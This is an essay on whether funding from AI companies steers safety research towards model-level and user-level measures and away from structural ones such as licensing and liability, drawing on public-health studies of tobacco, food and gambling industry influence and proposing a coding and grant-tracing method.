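# How AI company funding shapes which safety measures are studied and evaluated

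## The question and how to sort safety measures

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, whether through a model's own behaviour or through the way a company deploys it. Much of the money for this work comes from labs, the companies that develop frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Labs employ their own safety researchers and give outside researchers grants and in-kind support, such as computing credits or access to models. Foundations and individuals whose wealth comes from AI companies also fund the work.

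AI companies have a stake in which safety measures researchers study. If a study shows that better training makes a chatbot safer, the company can adopt the training and keep selling, but it loses customers if a study shows that children should not have the chatbot at all. Public health researchers have long asked whether tobacco, alcohol and food companies steer science towards remedies that don't reduce sales. For AI, a testable version of this question is whether company funding lowers the share of work that otherwise similar researchers do on structural measures. Structural measures, such as release limits, licensing and legal liability, change the rules, incentives or scale of AI development and deployment.

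It is hard to find otherwise similar researchers to compare, because labs mostly fund computer scientists, who are more likely than law professors to work on model training regardless of who funds them. A simple comparison would therefore show a gap between lab-funded and other researchers even if the money changed nobody's choices. A fair comparison holds discipline, career stage, year and earlier research topics constant, as far as the data allow.

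The share of structural work can fall while the amount stays the same. Suppose a researcher publishes two structural papers and eight others, then wins a lab grant and publishes two structural papers and eighteen others over the next few years. The structural share has fallen from 20% to 10%. Whether the drop matters depends on how scarce the attention of policymakers and younger researchers is. A test of the claim should therefore report counts as well as shares. The claim fails if lab-funded researchers do proportionally as much structural work as their peers.

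### Biased questions and biased answers

The public-health version of this inquiry is called commercial determinants of health. The World Health Organization's *Commercial determinants of health* (2023) defines these as "private sector activities that affect people's health, directly or indirectly, positively or negatively", and lists research funding among the channels of influence, along with lobbying and product design. Earlier definitions covered only harm. *An overview of the commercial determinants of health* (Mialon, 2020), for example, used one limited to strategies for promoting products and choices that damage health. In *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health* (2023), Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues chose neutral wording because companies also make things people need. They traced companies' influence from political and economic systems down to what individuals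 consume, and counted the shaping of science as one of seven kinds of commercial practice.

Mialon lists education and voluntary initiatives as the solutions industries prefer, and Wilcock, Hopkin and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial Determinants of Health*, describe tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies promoting personal responsibility. If AI follows this pattern, labs will probably be willing to fund work on advice for users and on labs' own voluntary commitments.

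Agenda bias is a funder's influence on which questions researchers ask, and outcome bias is a funder's influence on the answers their studies report. In the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the public-health researcher Lisa Bero named four points at which bias can enter a study: the choice of question, the method, the conduct of the work, and publication. Agenda bias enters at the choice of question, and outcome bias enters at the other three points.

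Funding can bias a field's answers without biasing its questions, and vice versa. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* reviews company-funded trials that compared antipsychotic drugs. The three results in its title can hardly all be right, but they are what one would expect if each maker's trials tended to favour its own drug. Every sponsor was asking which drug works better, so the bias within that set of trials lay in the answers. Coca-Cola's funding is an example of bias in the questions. According to an analysis that Bero cited, the company was much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar. Even if every one of those exercise studies were accurate, the evidence as a whole would still be skewed away from the effects of sugar.

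The claim that AI company funding shapes which safety measures are studied is a claim about agenda bias. A single paper cannot reveal this bias, and peer review will not catch it, because a paper on model training can be sound regardless of why its topic was chosen. The bias can be detected, if at all, only by sorting a large body of work by topic and comparing funders.

### One harm, three levels

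Three categories are enough to sort safety measures by topic. Model-level measures change or test the AI system itself. User-level measures rely on users to behave differently. Structural measures change rules, incentives or scale.

A chatbot can harm users by deepening their emotional dependence on it. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) cites research on this harm among adolescents who use companion chatbots.

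At the model level, the lab retrains the chatbot by rewarding answers that point a lonely user towards friends or a counsellor, and penalising flattery and pleas to keep talking. The user doesn't have to do anything and may never notice the change.

At the user level, the lab adds a break reminder, a message that appears after a long session. The lab writes a few lines of code, but nothing changes unless the user, who already struggles with self-control, makes the effort to close the window.

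Structural measures include age limits and liability. An age limit excludes a group of users altogether. Liability lets injured users or their families recover money from the maker, which makes the harm expensive for the company and leaves it to choose a remedy. It might well choose to retrain the model. Because structural measures often work by causing model-level ones, a coder should record only what a proposal changes directly, not what it might lead to.

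Real responses to AI incidents mix different levels of safety measures. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues classified the reported responses to thousands of AI incidents from three public databases. In one case, OpenAI was criticised for how ChatGPT handled users in distress. It changed how ChatGPT answers questions about personal challenges, which is a model-level measure, and added reminders to take breaks, which are user-level. In another case, a teenager's parents sued OpenAI, which is a structural response.

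The levels do not rank measures by merit. Retraining may well be the best option for this harm because it reaches every user at once, including the dependent adults an age limit misses, and does not require legislation. An age limit also harms some people. Parikh and colleagues note that chatbots extend mental-health support to people who have little of it, and that moderate use could help where extreme use harms. However, a lab that earns more the longer people talk has a reason to stop retraining early, and liability would give it a reason to continue. Which measure works best has to be determined from evidence for each harm. A low share of structural measures would be worrying only if funding, rather than the merits of the measures, explained it.

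### How to code a measure

A coder asks three things about each measure: what it changes, who must act for it to work, and who bears the cost.

The answer to the first question determines the measure's level. The second question checks that answer, because labels can be misleading. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, found that different documents use "red teaming" and "risk management" for different actions by different people. A measure that does nothing until the user acts is user-level, even if the company calls it a product safeguard.

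A measure's cost to labs does not determine its level, but recording that cost allows a test of motive. Labs presumably dislike structural measures that reduce their sales, but not all structural measures do, and a licensing regime might even suit a large lab by keeping small rivals out. Conversely, some retraining is expensive for a lab if it makes a chatbot less absorbing. If self-interest drives agenda bias, lab money should draw researchers away from measures that are costly to labs, at any level. Gilmore and colleagues add a reason to ask about the cost of the harm too, which is that families and governments pay for damage when nothing makes the company pay.

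Some measures deserve two codes, and a workable rule is to give the second only when the measure has two parts that could each stand alone. Similarly, when a regulator issues a mandate and the company then changes its own governance, Popchanovska and colleagues record both. Papers with two codes can count half towards each level or fully towards both, as long as the analyst picks one method before seeing the results.

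The table applies the three questions to a dozen measures.

| Measure | What it changes | Who must act | Who bears the main cost | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining against flattery | The model's answers | Lab | Lab | Model |
| Output filter | What the system lets through | Lab | Lab, and users with harmless requests that it blocks | Model |
| Dangerous-capability test | Nothing directly; it measures the model | Lab or outside tester | Whoever pays for the test | Model |
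| Break reminder | The user's habits | User | User | User |
| AI literacy course | The user's knowledge | Schools, users | Schools, users | User |
| Parental controls | A child's use | Parents | Parents | User; also structural if a law sets strict defaults |
| Usage policy | What users may do | Users, unless the lab enforces it | Users; the lab if it turns customers away | User or structural, depending on enforcement |
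| Staged release | How many people get the system, and when | Lab | Lab, through later sales | Structural; also model if tests gate each stage |
| Third-party audit | Depends on what a bad result triggers | Auditor and lab | Lab or public funder | Model; also structural if a bad result can block release |
| Company safety framework | The lab's own release rules | Lab | Lab | Structural if it can stop a release, otherwise model |
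| Age limit | Who may use the system | Lab or legislature | Lab, and the young people it shuts out | Structural |
| Liability | Who pays for harm | Courts, legislatures | Lab | Structural |

Parental controls in their usual form are user-level measures. The lab builds them into the product, but a parent has to find the setting, switch it on and keep a teenager from switching it off. A law requiring labs to ship the product with strict settings for every minor would change the rules for labs, so it would get a second code.

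Usage policies are terms that forbid certain uses of a model. A published ban alone depends on users complying with it, but a policy of refusing to sell to a whole class of customer limits deployment, so it belongs with the structural measures. Popchanovska and colleagues give an example from 2020, when several technology companies announced moratoria on selling facial recognition to police.

An audit's category depends on what happens after a bad result. An outside team that only tests a model and writes a report is doing model-level work, however independent it is. If a licence or a release depends on the outcome, the audit is part of a rule.

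Staged release and company safety frameworks are harder to classify. Staged release means giving a system to a few users first and widening access after safety checks. A safety framework is a document in which a lab commits itself to certain safeguards, or to a pause, if its models reach certain dangerous capabilities. Both can restrict the scale of deployment, which makes them structural by definition, but the lab can change them because it wrote them. Even so, a self-imposed delay keeps a system out of people's hands while it lasts, so it would go too far to say these measures restrict nothing. It would be a worse mistake here to count a lab's own framework together with a liability statute. If industries prefer voluntary initiatives, doing so would hide the pattern under study. The remedy is to mark every structural measure as voluntary or binding and report results for each group.

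Coders also need a residual code for measures that fit none of the three levels. For example, security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) guards against theft without changing how the model behaves, and assigning it to one of the levels would add noise.

### Checking the coding

Anyone who sorts papers alone can drift towards the answer they expect. Two people should therefore code the same sample independently, with authors, employers and acknowledgements hidden so that neither knows who paid. They then report how often they agreed, corrected for luck. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

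$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the proportion of papers on which the coders agreed, and $P_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each code. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose Ana and Ben each give 100 papers one main code.

| | Ben: model | Ben: user | Ben: structural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
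| Ana: model | 54 | 2 | 4 | 60 |
| Ana: user | 3 | 10 | 2 | 15 |
| Ana: structural | 5 | 2 | 18 | 25 |
| Total | 62 | 14 | 24 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 54 + 10 + 18 = 82 papers, so $P_o = 0.82$. Chance agreement is the product of their rates for each level, summed across levels, which is $0.60 \times 0.62 + 0.15 \times 0.14 + 0.25 \times 0.24 = 0.453$. This gives $\kappa = (0.82 - 0.453)/(1 - 0.453) = 0.67$. Values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement under the convention that Popchanovska and colleagues follow.

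Where papers can carry two codes, the coders make a separate yes-or-no decision for each level and calculate a kappa for each. This matters most when structural papers are rare, because coders can then agree on most papers by chance. If each coder marks 5 papers in 100 as structural and only 2 papers are marked by both, they agree on 94 of the 100. They would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only 0.37.

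The same thing can happen in practice. Popchanovska and colleagues had two annotators label 300 incident records with 32 subcategories, up to five per record. Pooled kappa was 0.76, but it was only 0.17 for one subcategory, protections against conflicts of interest. The annotators chose identical sets of labels for only 81 records. Three levels should be easier to apply than 32 subcategories, but disagreements will still concentrate at the structural border, where audits and frameworks sit, and the result depends on where that border is drawn.

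Honest disagreement between coders mostly makes an effect look smaller. Suppose the true structural share is 30% for other researchers and 20% for lab-funded ones, and coders mislabel one paper in ten in each direction, whoever funded it. They will see 34% and 26%, a gap of eight points instead of the true ten. Errors that depend on the funder are more dangerous because they can create a gap where none exists, so the coders should not see the acknowledgements.

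Language models could do most of the sorting. In the same validation, GPT-5-mini agreed with each annotator (kappa 0.84 and 0.88) more closely than the annotators agreed with each other. When Saeri and colleagues used models to extract measures from documents, the models sometimes invented, merged or dropped items. The team found models more useful for suggesting categories that a person then reviewed. Using OpenAI's model to sort research for a study of OpenAI's money is awkward, but a human check on a large sample of structural papers would address most of that concern.

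### Designing a measure and testing it

Each paper also needs a label for whether it designs or tests a measure. An engineer might design a better break reminder, and a psychologist might test it by giving it to half of a group of users and comparing the two halves' dependence three months later. For liability, a law professor might draft a standard of care, and an economist might test it by comparing injuries before and after a state adopts it.

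Without this label, a field could look balanced even if nobody knew whether its structural proposals worked. For example, a funder could support many essays on licensing but no study of a licensing regime. Outcome bias distorts results, so it is mainly a risk for tests, while agenda bias can affect both tests and essays.

Tests of structural measures are probably scarcer for reasons unrelated to funders. A researcher with access to a model can test a filter in an afternoon, but must wait for a law to pass before testing it. Parikh and colleagues suggest using natural experiments. When a government regulates AI or a platform changes its safety filters, researchers can compare people's health before and after, though they can't control when these changes happen. Lab-funded testers should therefore be compared with other testers, because a shortage of structural tests across the whole field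 is weak evidence about the influence of lab money.

### Comparison with the MIT taxonomy

Saeri and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the most thorough published attempt to sort AI safety measures. They extracted 831 measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including government guidance, academic reports and a California bill, and grouped the measures into four categories with 23 subcategories.

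| MIT category | Measures | Examples of subcategories | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | Risk management (125), safety decision frameworks (31) | Structural, mostly voluntary |
| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | Model safety engineering (38), model alignment (9) | Model |
| Operational process | 295 (36%) | Testing and auditing (127), staged deployment (8) | Split between model and structural |
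| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | Risk disclosure (44), user rights and recourse (19) | Mostly structural |

The remaining 16, including "safety culture", did not fit anywhere. Saeri and colleagues' categories match the three levels only loosely because the two schemes have different purposes. Saeri and colleagues tried sorting measures by who acts and by which risk a measure addresses, then settled on combining the stage in a system's life with whether the target is the technology or human behaviour. That suits a manager who wants a checklist better than it suits a study of funding. The largest subcategory, testing and auditing, groups a lab's internal evaluations with outside audits, which a coder looking for agenda bias has to separate.

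The MIT scheme has no separate category for user-level measures, and because it describes what an organisation can do, it does not include courts and regulators as actors. Popchanovska and colleagues found that they needed both to classify real incidents. They added a subcategory for training and support, and new categories for legal action, market pressure, restrictions on systems, and denial. At least one of the new categories appeared in 53% to 62% of the records they classified, depending on the database. They acknowledge that lawsuits get more news coverage than quiet engineering fixes. The true share of responses in these categories is therefore surely lower.

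The benchmark for lab-funded researchers has to be other researchers. Neither of these distributions can serve as the natural mix of safety measures, so a departure from one is not necessarily bias. Technical measures make up 12% of what the 13 documents recommend, but a single item such as "align the model" may cover thousands of papers, while a reporting duty may need hardly any research. Saeri and colleagues also warn that how often a measure appears need not reflect its importance or how widely organisations have adopted it.

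## What public health found about industry money and research topics

Public health researchers have looked for agenda bias in many industries. In 2018, Alice Fabbri, Lisa Bero and colleagues at the University of Sydney brought this work together in a scoping review, which maps the research on a question without combining the results into a single estimate. They searched three databases for work published up to September 2017, checked the reference lists of the studies they included, and asked experts for any they had missed. They accepted empirical studies and systematic reviews from any field on how industry sponsorship affects the choice of research topics. They excluded commentaries and studies that dealt only with methods, results or conclusions, so the review covers agenda bias but not outcome bias.

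Thirty-six articles qualified. The table follows the summary in the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018).

| Type of study | Articles | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic counts | 19 | Compared the topics of studies with different sponsors | Companies favour topics that lead to something they can sell |
| Document studies | 7 | Read internal files from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries | Companies had strategies for reshaping entire fields |
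| Surveys and interviews | 10 | Asked researchers about industry funding | Funded researchers tended to shift towards applied work with commercial uses |

The internal files showed that companies set research agendas that supported their policy positions, chose topics that would protect them in lawsuits, and spread these agendas through conferences, committees and joint projects with outsiders. A conference can reach researchers who never take a company's money, so comparing funded and unfunded researchers would understate this kind of influence.

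The topic counts are snapshots, so they show that company money and commercial topics go together, but not whether the money changed what researchers did or went to people who were already doing it. The files are better evidence of intent, but many became public through lawsuits, so they probably over-represent the worst behaviour.

Surveys have a different problem, because researchers may not notice what shapes their choices. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* raises this objection. It also points out that some earlier studies of collaboration between companies and universities found that academic agendas had tilted towards private needs, while others found no significant tilt. In Fabbri's review, whether researchers accepted industry money tended to match their opinions on how much say industry should have. The money may change opinions, or people who are already comfortable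 with industry may be the ones who apply for it.

Quantitative research is scarce in the wider field too. *Characteristics of commercial determinants of health research on corporate activities* (Burgess, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) examined 116 articles on corporate activities that affect health, of which only eight used quantitative or mixed methods.

The topic counts also sort research mainly by commercial value, which only roughly indicates whether company money draws researchers away from structural remedies. Cases from particular industries give more direct evidence on that question.

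### Food, tobacco and gambling

Before the study that found Coca-Cola's preference for exercise research over sugar research, mentioned earlier, Fabbri and Bero compared topics by funder across 213 trials and 121 observational studies on nutrition and obesity. Too few of the studies disclosed food-industry money for firm conclusions. Bero (2018), in *Influences on evidence*, reported that 67% of the trials that did disclose it tested changes to specific nutrients, while trials with other funding also covered whole foods and combinations of foods.

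They then started from the funders. For *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda* (Cambridge University Press), they and Taylor Holland searched the websites of ten large food companies for lists of funded projects, then looked for the publications from each project. Only Coca-Cola and a research centre belonging to Mars gave enough detail. The 37 projects these two funded led to 204 publications, of which 40.7% were about physical activity and 22.1% about single nutrients. About a tenth dealt with highly processed foods, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*.

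Exercise and a sugar tax are both remedies for obesity. Exercise depends on each person's effort and costs a drinks company nothing, whereas a tax raises the price of its drinks for everyone. A researcher on a study of Coca-Cola's funding in Spain made this connection when he told the University of Sydney that the study's lessons could apply to countries such as Australia, which had not adopted a sugar tax despite the World Health Organization's recommendation.

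The 204 publications have no comparison group, so some of the 40.7% might reflect the large size of exercise science as a field. But a company that sells drinks has no obvious scientific reason to make exercise its main research topic, and reporters had already uncovered Coca-Cola's efforts to shift attention from sugary drinks to inactivity. A more serious weakness is that only two of the ten companies published usable lists, so it is not known what the other eight funded.

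Tobacco companies left a much fuller record. They set up a research council in 1954, and by 1986 it had awarded $130 million in grants and funded nearly 2,600 papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) draws on the historical literature to describe how the council spent the money. Most of it went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually chose the projects. They rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive and sought out studies that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

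When governments began to consider smoke-free rules, a structural measure, the tobacco industry founded the Center for Indoor Air Research. *Tobacco in Australia* describes the centre's purpose as funding projects that would support resistance to those rules. Bero told the National Academies workshop that the centre's peer-reviewed research covered questions such as whether carpet fumes were harmful and whether an office plant improved the air, and that none of it focused on secondhand smoke. A smaller set of projects studied secondhand smoke, but these were not peer reviewed and were used in court cases.

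Bero describes how the companies' allies used the results to argue that governments should regulate other indoor pollutants instead. They were proposing a structural remedy rather than telling people to take responsibility for their own lungs, but somebody else would have paid for it. The industry wanted to avoid measures that cost it money, whether structural or individual.

Remedies that change the product are the closest parallel to model-level measures. Cigarette makers, for example, promoted filters. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) counts filters among the partly effective fixes that industries have oversold. A later example is tobacco harm reduction, which moves smokers to less dangerous products such as e-cigarettes. Hendlin (2019) found that industry-funded articles strongly favoured it, while articles without industry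 funding were evenly divided. This is evidence about authors' positions rather than their choice of topic. The even split also means that many researchers with no industry money support the industry's preferred remedy, and a remedy that suits a company can still be a good idea.

Research funded by gambling companies tends to stress the psychological and genetic traits of people who become addicted, Bero said at the National Academies workshop, and tobacco companies once promoted a similar theory about smokers. If addiction stems from the traits of certain people, the natural remedies are screening, counselling and advice to gamble responsibly, but if it stems from the games, regulators might limit stakes or slow down the machines. Both explanations can be partly true, but only the second threatens revenue from all players. Bero gave no figures for gambling, so this case is weaker evidence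 than the one from food.

### Individual remedies and system remedies

The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein built a general argument on this contrast in 2022. They distinguished the "i-frame", which treats a social problem as a matter of individual behaviour, from the "s-frame", which treats it as a matter of the rules and incentives people live under. Both had spent years on i-frame remedies such as nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, and had come to think this was a mistake.

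Their reasons were that nudges had produced disappointingly small effects and that work on nudges had drawn attention and support away from taxes and regulation. They added that companies opposed to regulation had long encouraged the i-frame, for example in debates about obesity and plastic waste. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give a similar example from climate change, where fossil fuel companies sponsored work on the personal carbon footprint.

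Critics replied that the two kinds of remedy often work together. Behavioural scientists also help governments design taxes and write rules, and a cheap nudge with a small effect can be worth having when no legislature will pass a tax. Some doubted that the i-frame had crowded out anything, since carbon taxes and sugar taxes have powerful opponents who would have fought them anyway.

The dispute is over whether individual remedies displace systemic ones. Research on chatbot break reminders could indirectly do harm if a government required the reminders and then considered the problem dealt with, but it could indirectly help if the reminders failed publicly and built support for an age limit. Whether displacement occurs probably depends on the policy. Agenda bias could exist either way, but it would do much less damage if displacement were rare.

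Chater and Loewenstein's distinction doesn't cover all three levels of AI safety measures. Break reminders are i-frame and liability is s-frame, but retraining a chatbot is neither, since it requires nothing of users and leaves the company's incentives unchanged. Their argument is therefore a reason to be suspicious of lab funding for user-level measures, but it applies much less to lab funding for model-level ones.

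### Six mechanisms in technology research

The biologist Joseph Bak-Coleman, the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor and their co-authors describe how technology companies can shape research on their own products. They argue from examples, mostly about social media and especially Meta, which show what can happen but not how often.

Technology companies collect data on their users through their products, so they are well placed to notice harm before anyone else. Their researchers sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish. A company can announce a harm along with its fix if the fix is inexpensive, but has a reason to keep quiet if the only fix would hurt profits. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claims that the company had hidden research on risks to children using virtual reality and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect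 sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

**Selective publication.** A company can publish its successes and leave out its failures without saying anything false. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts. Facebook banned them during a surge in hate speech in 2020, and hate speech then declined on all platforms, so some of the fall might have happened without the bans. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no Facebook paper on an intervention that had failed. People who read only about successes would overrate product fixes in general, which could make structural measures look unnecessary.

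**Design bias** occurs when researchers' choices in planning a study make a finding of harm less likely. An experiment in which people quit social media for a few weeks may miss damage that built up over years. Statistical cutoffs also matter. A study of the 2020 US election found that leaving Facebook reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect, was 0.015. After the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested, it rose to 0.076, above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so they did not count the effect as significant. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers had accepted anything under 0.1. The correction was good practice, and the problem is the looser standard for benefits.

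The choice of research question can also favor a particular result. Drug trials sponsored by the maker are about 30% more likely to find that the drug works, even when their methods look as rigorous as those of other trials. Bero suspects that the difference comes from how the questions are framed and from selective reporting. For example, a trial that compares a new drug with a placebo may not show that a rival's older drug works better. Agenda bias and outcome bias can therefore be hard to separate.

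In **industrial selection**, a company chooses from a varied group of scientists, funds those whose existing topics or methods suit it, and does not interfere with their work. Drug companies did this with cardiologists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective, though everyone involved may have been honest. The money helped those cardiologists publish more and rise in their field, where they could influence which work others did.

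In **industrial distraction**, a company funds sound research on causes of a harm other than its own product. The older tobacco strategy was to attack the evidence directly, which an industry memo quoted at the National Academies workshop summed up as "doubt is our product". *The Science for Profit Model*, which catalogues corporate strategies across industries, describes distracting studies as potentially good science whose focus guarantees results that are safe for the sponsor. In social media research, the other cause is often the user. Facebook produced a study arguing that users were more responsible than its algorithm for polarisation, and Google, Facebook and Twitter all supported research on labels that discourage people from sharing misinformation.

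Companies can cut off data that outside researchers need. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used widely, and X told some researchers to delete the data they held or pay $42,000 a month. When Meta did share data through a programme called Social Science One, researchers waited almost two years for it, then found after several papers had used the dataset that it lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. The independent observer of a later collaboration described it as "independence by permission" because Meta had to approve every experimental design.

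Restricting access to data changes what researchers study as well as slowing their work. Outside researchers could usually see what people posted on social media platforms but not how the platforms ranked those posts, so they studied the people. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think this pushed the field towards user behaviour and away from platform design. A study that only traced grants would miss this effect because no grant was involved.

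### How a field can shift when nobody changes topic

Industrial selection is easy to underestimate because each step looks harmless. To illustrate how the steps add up, suppose a field has 100 researchers, 60 working on model-level measures and 40 on structural ones. Each publishes two papers a year, so 40% of the papers are about structural measures.

A lab now gives grants to half of the model-level researchers. They hire assistants, buy computing time and publish four papers a year instead of two. The other 70 researchers still publish two each. The 60 model-level researchers now publish 180 papers a year in total, and the structural researchers still publish 80. The structural share of papers has dropped from 40% to 31%, although nobody has changed topic or softened a conclusion.

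Next, suppose the whole generation retires. Universities fill the same 100 posts with former students from each side, in proportion to how much that side has published. The students keep their supervisors' topics, and the lab again funds half of the model-level group. The table shows this process, with numbers rounded to whole people.

| | Model-level researchers | Structural researchers | Model-level papers a year | Structural papers a year | Structural share |
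|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grants | 60 | 40 | 120 | 80 | 40% |
| First generation | 60 | 40 | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| Second generation | 69 | 31 | 207 | 62 | 23% |
| Third generation | 77 | 23 | 231 | 46 | 17% |

In general, if $s$ is the proportion of researchers who do structural work, and the average model-level researcher publishes $m$ times as much as a structural one, the proportion in the next generation is

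$$s' = \frac{s}{s + m(1 - s)}$$

Here $m$ is 1.5, because half of the model-level group publishes twice as much. The result is sensitive to $m$. If grants raised output by only 10%, $m$ would be 1.05, and the structural share would fall from 40% to about 37% over three generations. If a foundation gave the same support to half of the structural researchers, $m$ would be 1 and the mix would not change.

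The number of structural papers stays at 80 in the first generation and falls only when the universities replace people. It would not fall if the lab's money paid for extra posts without affecting the existing ones. Real hiring committees also consider more than the number of papers, and students do change topics.

The example shows why the claim is hard to test. A fair comparison of individual researchers would control for their earlier topics, and here it would find no effect of lab money, because every researcher, funded or not, studies the same topics after the grants as before. Yet the field has changed a great deal. Whether lab money changes the field is therefore a separate question from whether it changes individual researchers.

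### Does the comparison carry over to AI?

Computer scientist Mohamed Abdalla and medical researcher Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies with tobacco companies. They identified four purposes that academic funding can serve from the history of tobacco: improving a company's image, influencing universities' decisions, influencing researchers' questions and plans, and finding sympathetic academics. They then looked for matching behaviour among 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

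They found many examples. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had an organiser with a current or recent tie to one of these companies. The exception featured the heads of AI at four big banks. Several of the companies had founded the Partnership on AI to study AI's effects on society. Access Now, a human rights group, left the partnership and said it had not seen it change its corporate members' attitudes. Google itself has used the argument that money taints research to dismiss critical work by a group that its rival Oracle funded.

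These facts show that companies were present wherever academics discussed the ethics of AI, but not that the discussion would have been different without them. Many senior people in machine learning have worked for a technology company, so workshops on any topic might have looked similar. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that their comparison with the tobacco industry is imperfect and that they cannot prove intent. Historians know what tobacco executives intended because courts forced the companies to release their files, and no such archive exists for AI labs. Abdalla and Abdalla believe industry money distorts research whether or not anyone means it to. Industrial selection makes this plausible, but evidence about motives cannot settle it, so the research topics themselves have to be counted.

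AI also differs from tobacco in having large benefits. Public health officials want fewer people to smoke, but few people want to reduce the use of AI as a whole. Medicine is a better comparison, because drug companies sell products that save lives and must run many of the trials themselves. Even so, *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)* points out that they fund research on treatments rather than on prevention, which would compete with their market. A company's research is more valuable when its product is useful, but that doesn't make its choice of topics neutral.

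Tobacco companies spent decades denying that their product caused cancer, whereas AI labs have warned the public about their own technology. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Labs would now find it hard to deny the danger, and their warnings have probably helped researchers raise money for safety work of every kind. But a company can be frank about a danger and still prefer some remedies to others. If a lab describes the danger as an unsolved technical problem, the natural response is more technical research, much of which only the lab can carry out. However, lab leaders have at times asked for regulation, including licensing, which we would not expect from a simple comparison with tobacco.

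Only whoever holds a model can apply some remedies. Outsiders cannot retrain a lab's private model, so labs would do a large share of the model-level work even if they had no commercial interest in the result. A high proportion of such work inside labs is therefore weak evidence of bias. Grants to outside researchers are better evidence, because a lab could fund a law professor's study of liability just as easily as model-level work. Researchers also have freer access to AI than to social media data, at least for studies of how models behave, because anyone can question a public chatbot and some developers let people download their models. But companies keep the records of how millions of people use their chatbots, and research on emotional dependence needs those records most.

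Companies in some industries resisted changing their products. Car makers fought safety regulation by blaming drivers and pedestrians, when safer cars were part of the answer. Social media companies funded research on users when critics wanted to examine the algorithm. These cases suggest that labs will favour user-level measures, but they give no reason to expect labs to favour model-level ones. The nutrition studies do give such a reason, since food companies liked research on single nutrients, which they could add to a product and advertise. Companies seem to welcome research on changing the product when the change helps sales, and to avoid it when the change would hurt sales or amount to an admission of fault.

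Much AI safety research also helps sales. Training that makes a model follow instructions reliably and refuse fewer harmless requests makes it both safer and more useful, and business customers want a model that doesn't make things up. Tobacco companies never had much research of this kind to fund. A lab therefore has an ordinary commercial reason to pay for model-level work, even if it has no plan to distract anyone. Fabbri's review found the same preference for marketable research across industries in its 19 topic counts. If that preference shapes what labs fund, their grants should include many projects on making models more reliable and few on making companion chatbots less absorbing.

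## Tracing the grants

An investigator needs a list of grants to check that prediction. No general rule requires companies to publish one, so the investigator has to compile it from funders' databases, tax filings and calls for proposals. Each entry records the grant's funder, recipient, amount and date, the text of the call, and the level of measure the money supports.

The call for proposals is worth finding because it shows which kinds of projects the funder was willing to consider before anyone applied. If the call admits only technical projects, all the winners will be technical. If it is open to every kind of project and the winners are still all technical, then either few people proposed non-technical projects or the reviewers turned them down.

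### Where the figures come from

The most useful guide is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from an online platform for funding projects. It draws partly on public databases, which have large gaps. Coefficient Giving, the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety, listed about $287 million of 2026 grants from its two relevant funds. Its database omitted a $160 million grant to an organisation named Resolution, more than $70 million for the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute. These three grants total about $240 million, nearly as much as all the grants listed for the year.

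American charities and foundations also list their grants in annual tax returns. The returns appear long after the grants are made and usually describe each grant's purpose in a few words. They don't cover money that a company gives directly.

Each grant amount needs a note on whether it has been paid, because funders announce money long before they pay it. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for a few wealthy donors, published its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, it had paid out only $6.15 million of the $34.33 million it recommended. Another $8.83 million depended on recipients finding matching donations. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes by late September 2026 and paid out nearly $200 million, according to a news report that Manifund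 cites.

Grant totals can also count the same money twice. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. The $70 million that Coefficient announced later covers two years and may well include that grant, so adding the two figures to get $106 million may count $36 million twice. Intermediaries create the same risk. Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. A safe rule is to count money once, when it leaves its original source, and to classify it by the topic the final recipient spends it on.

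Company money reaches safety research through four channels: labs' internal budgets, direct grants and in-kind support, funds that labs pool with governments, and philanthropy with money that came from labs. The investigator should distinguish them because labs' control over research topics varies by channel.

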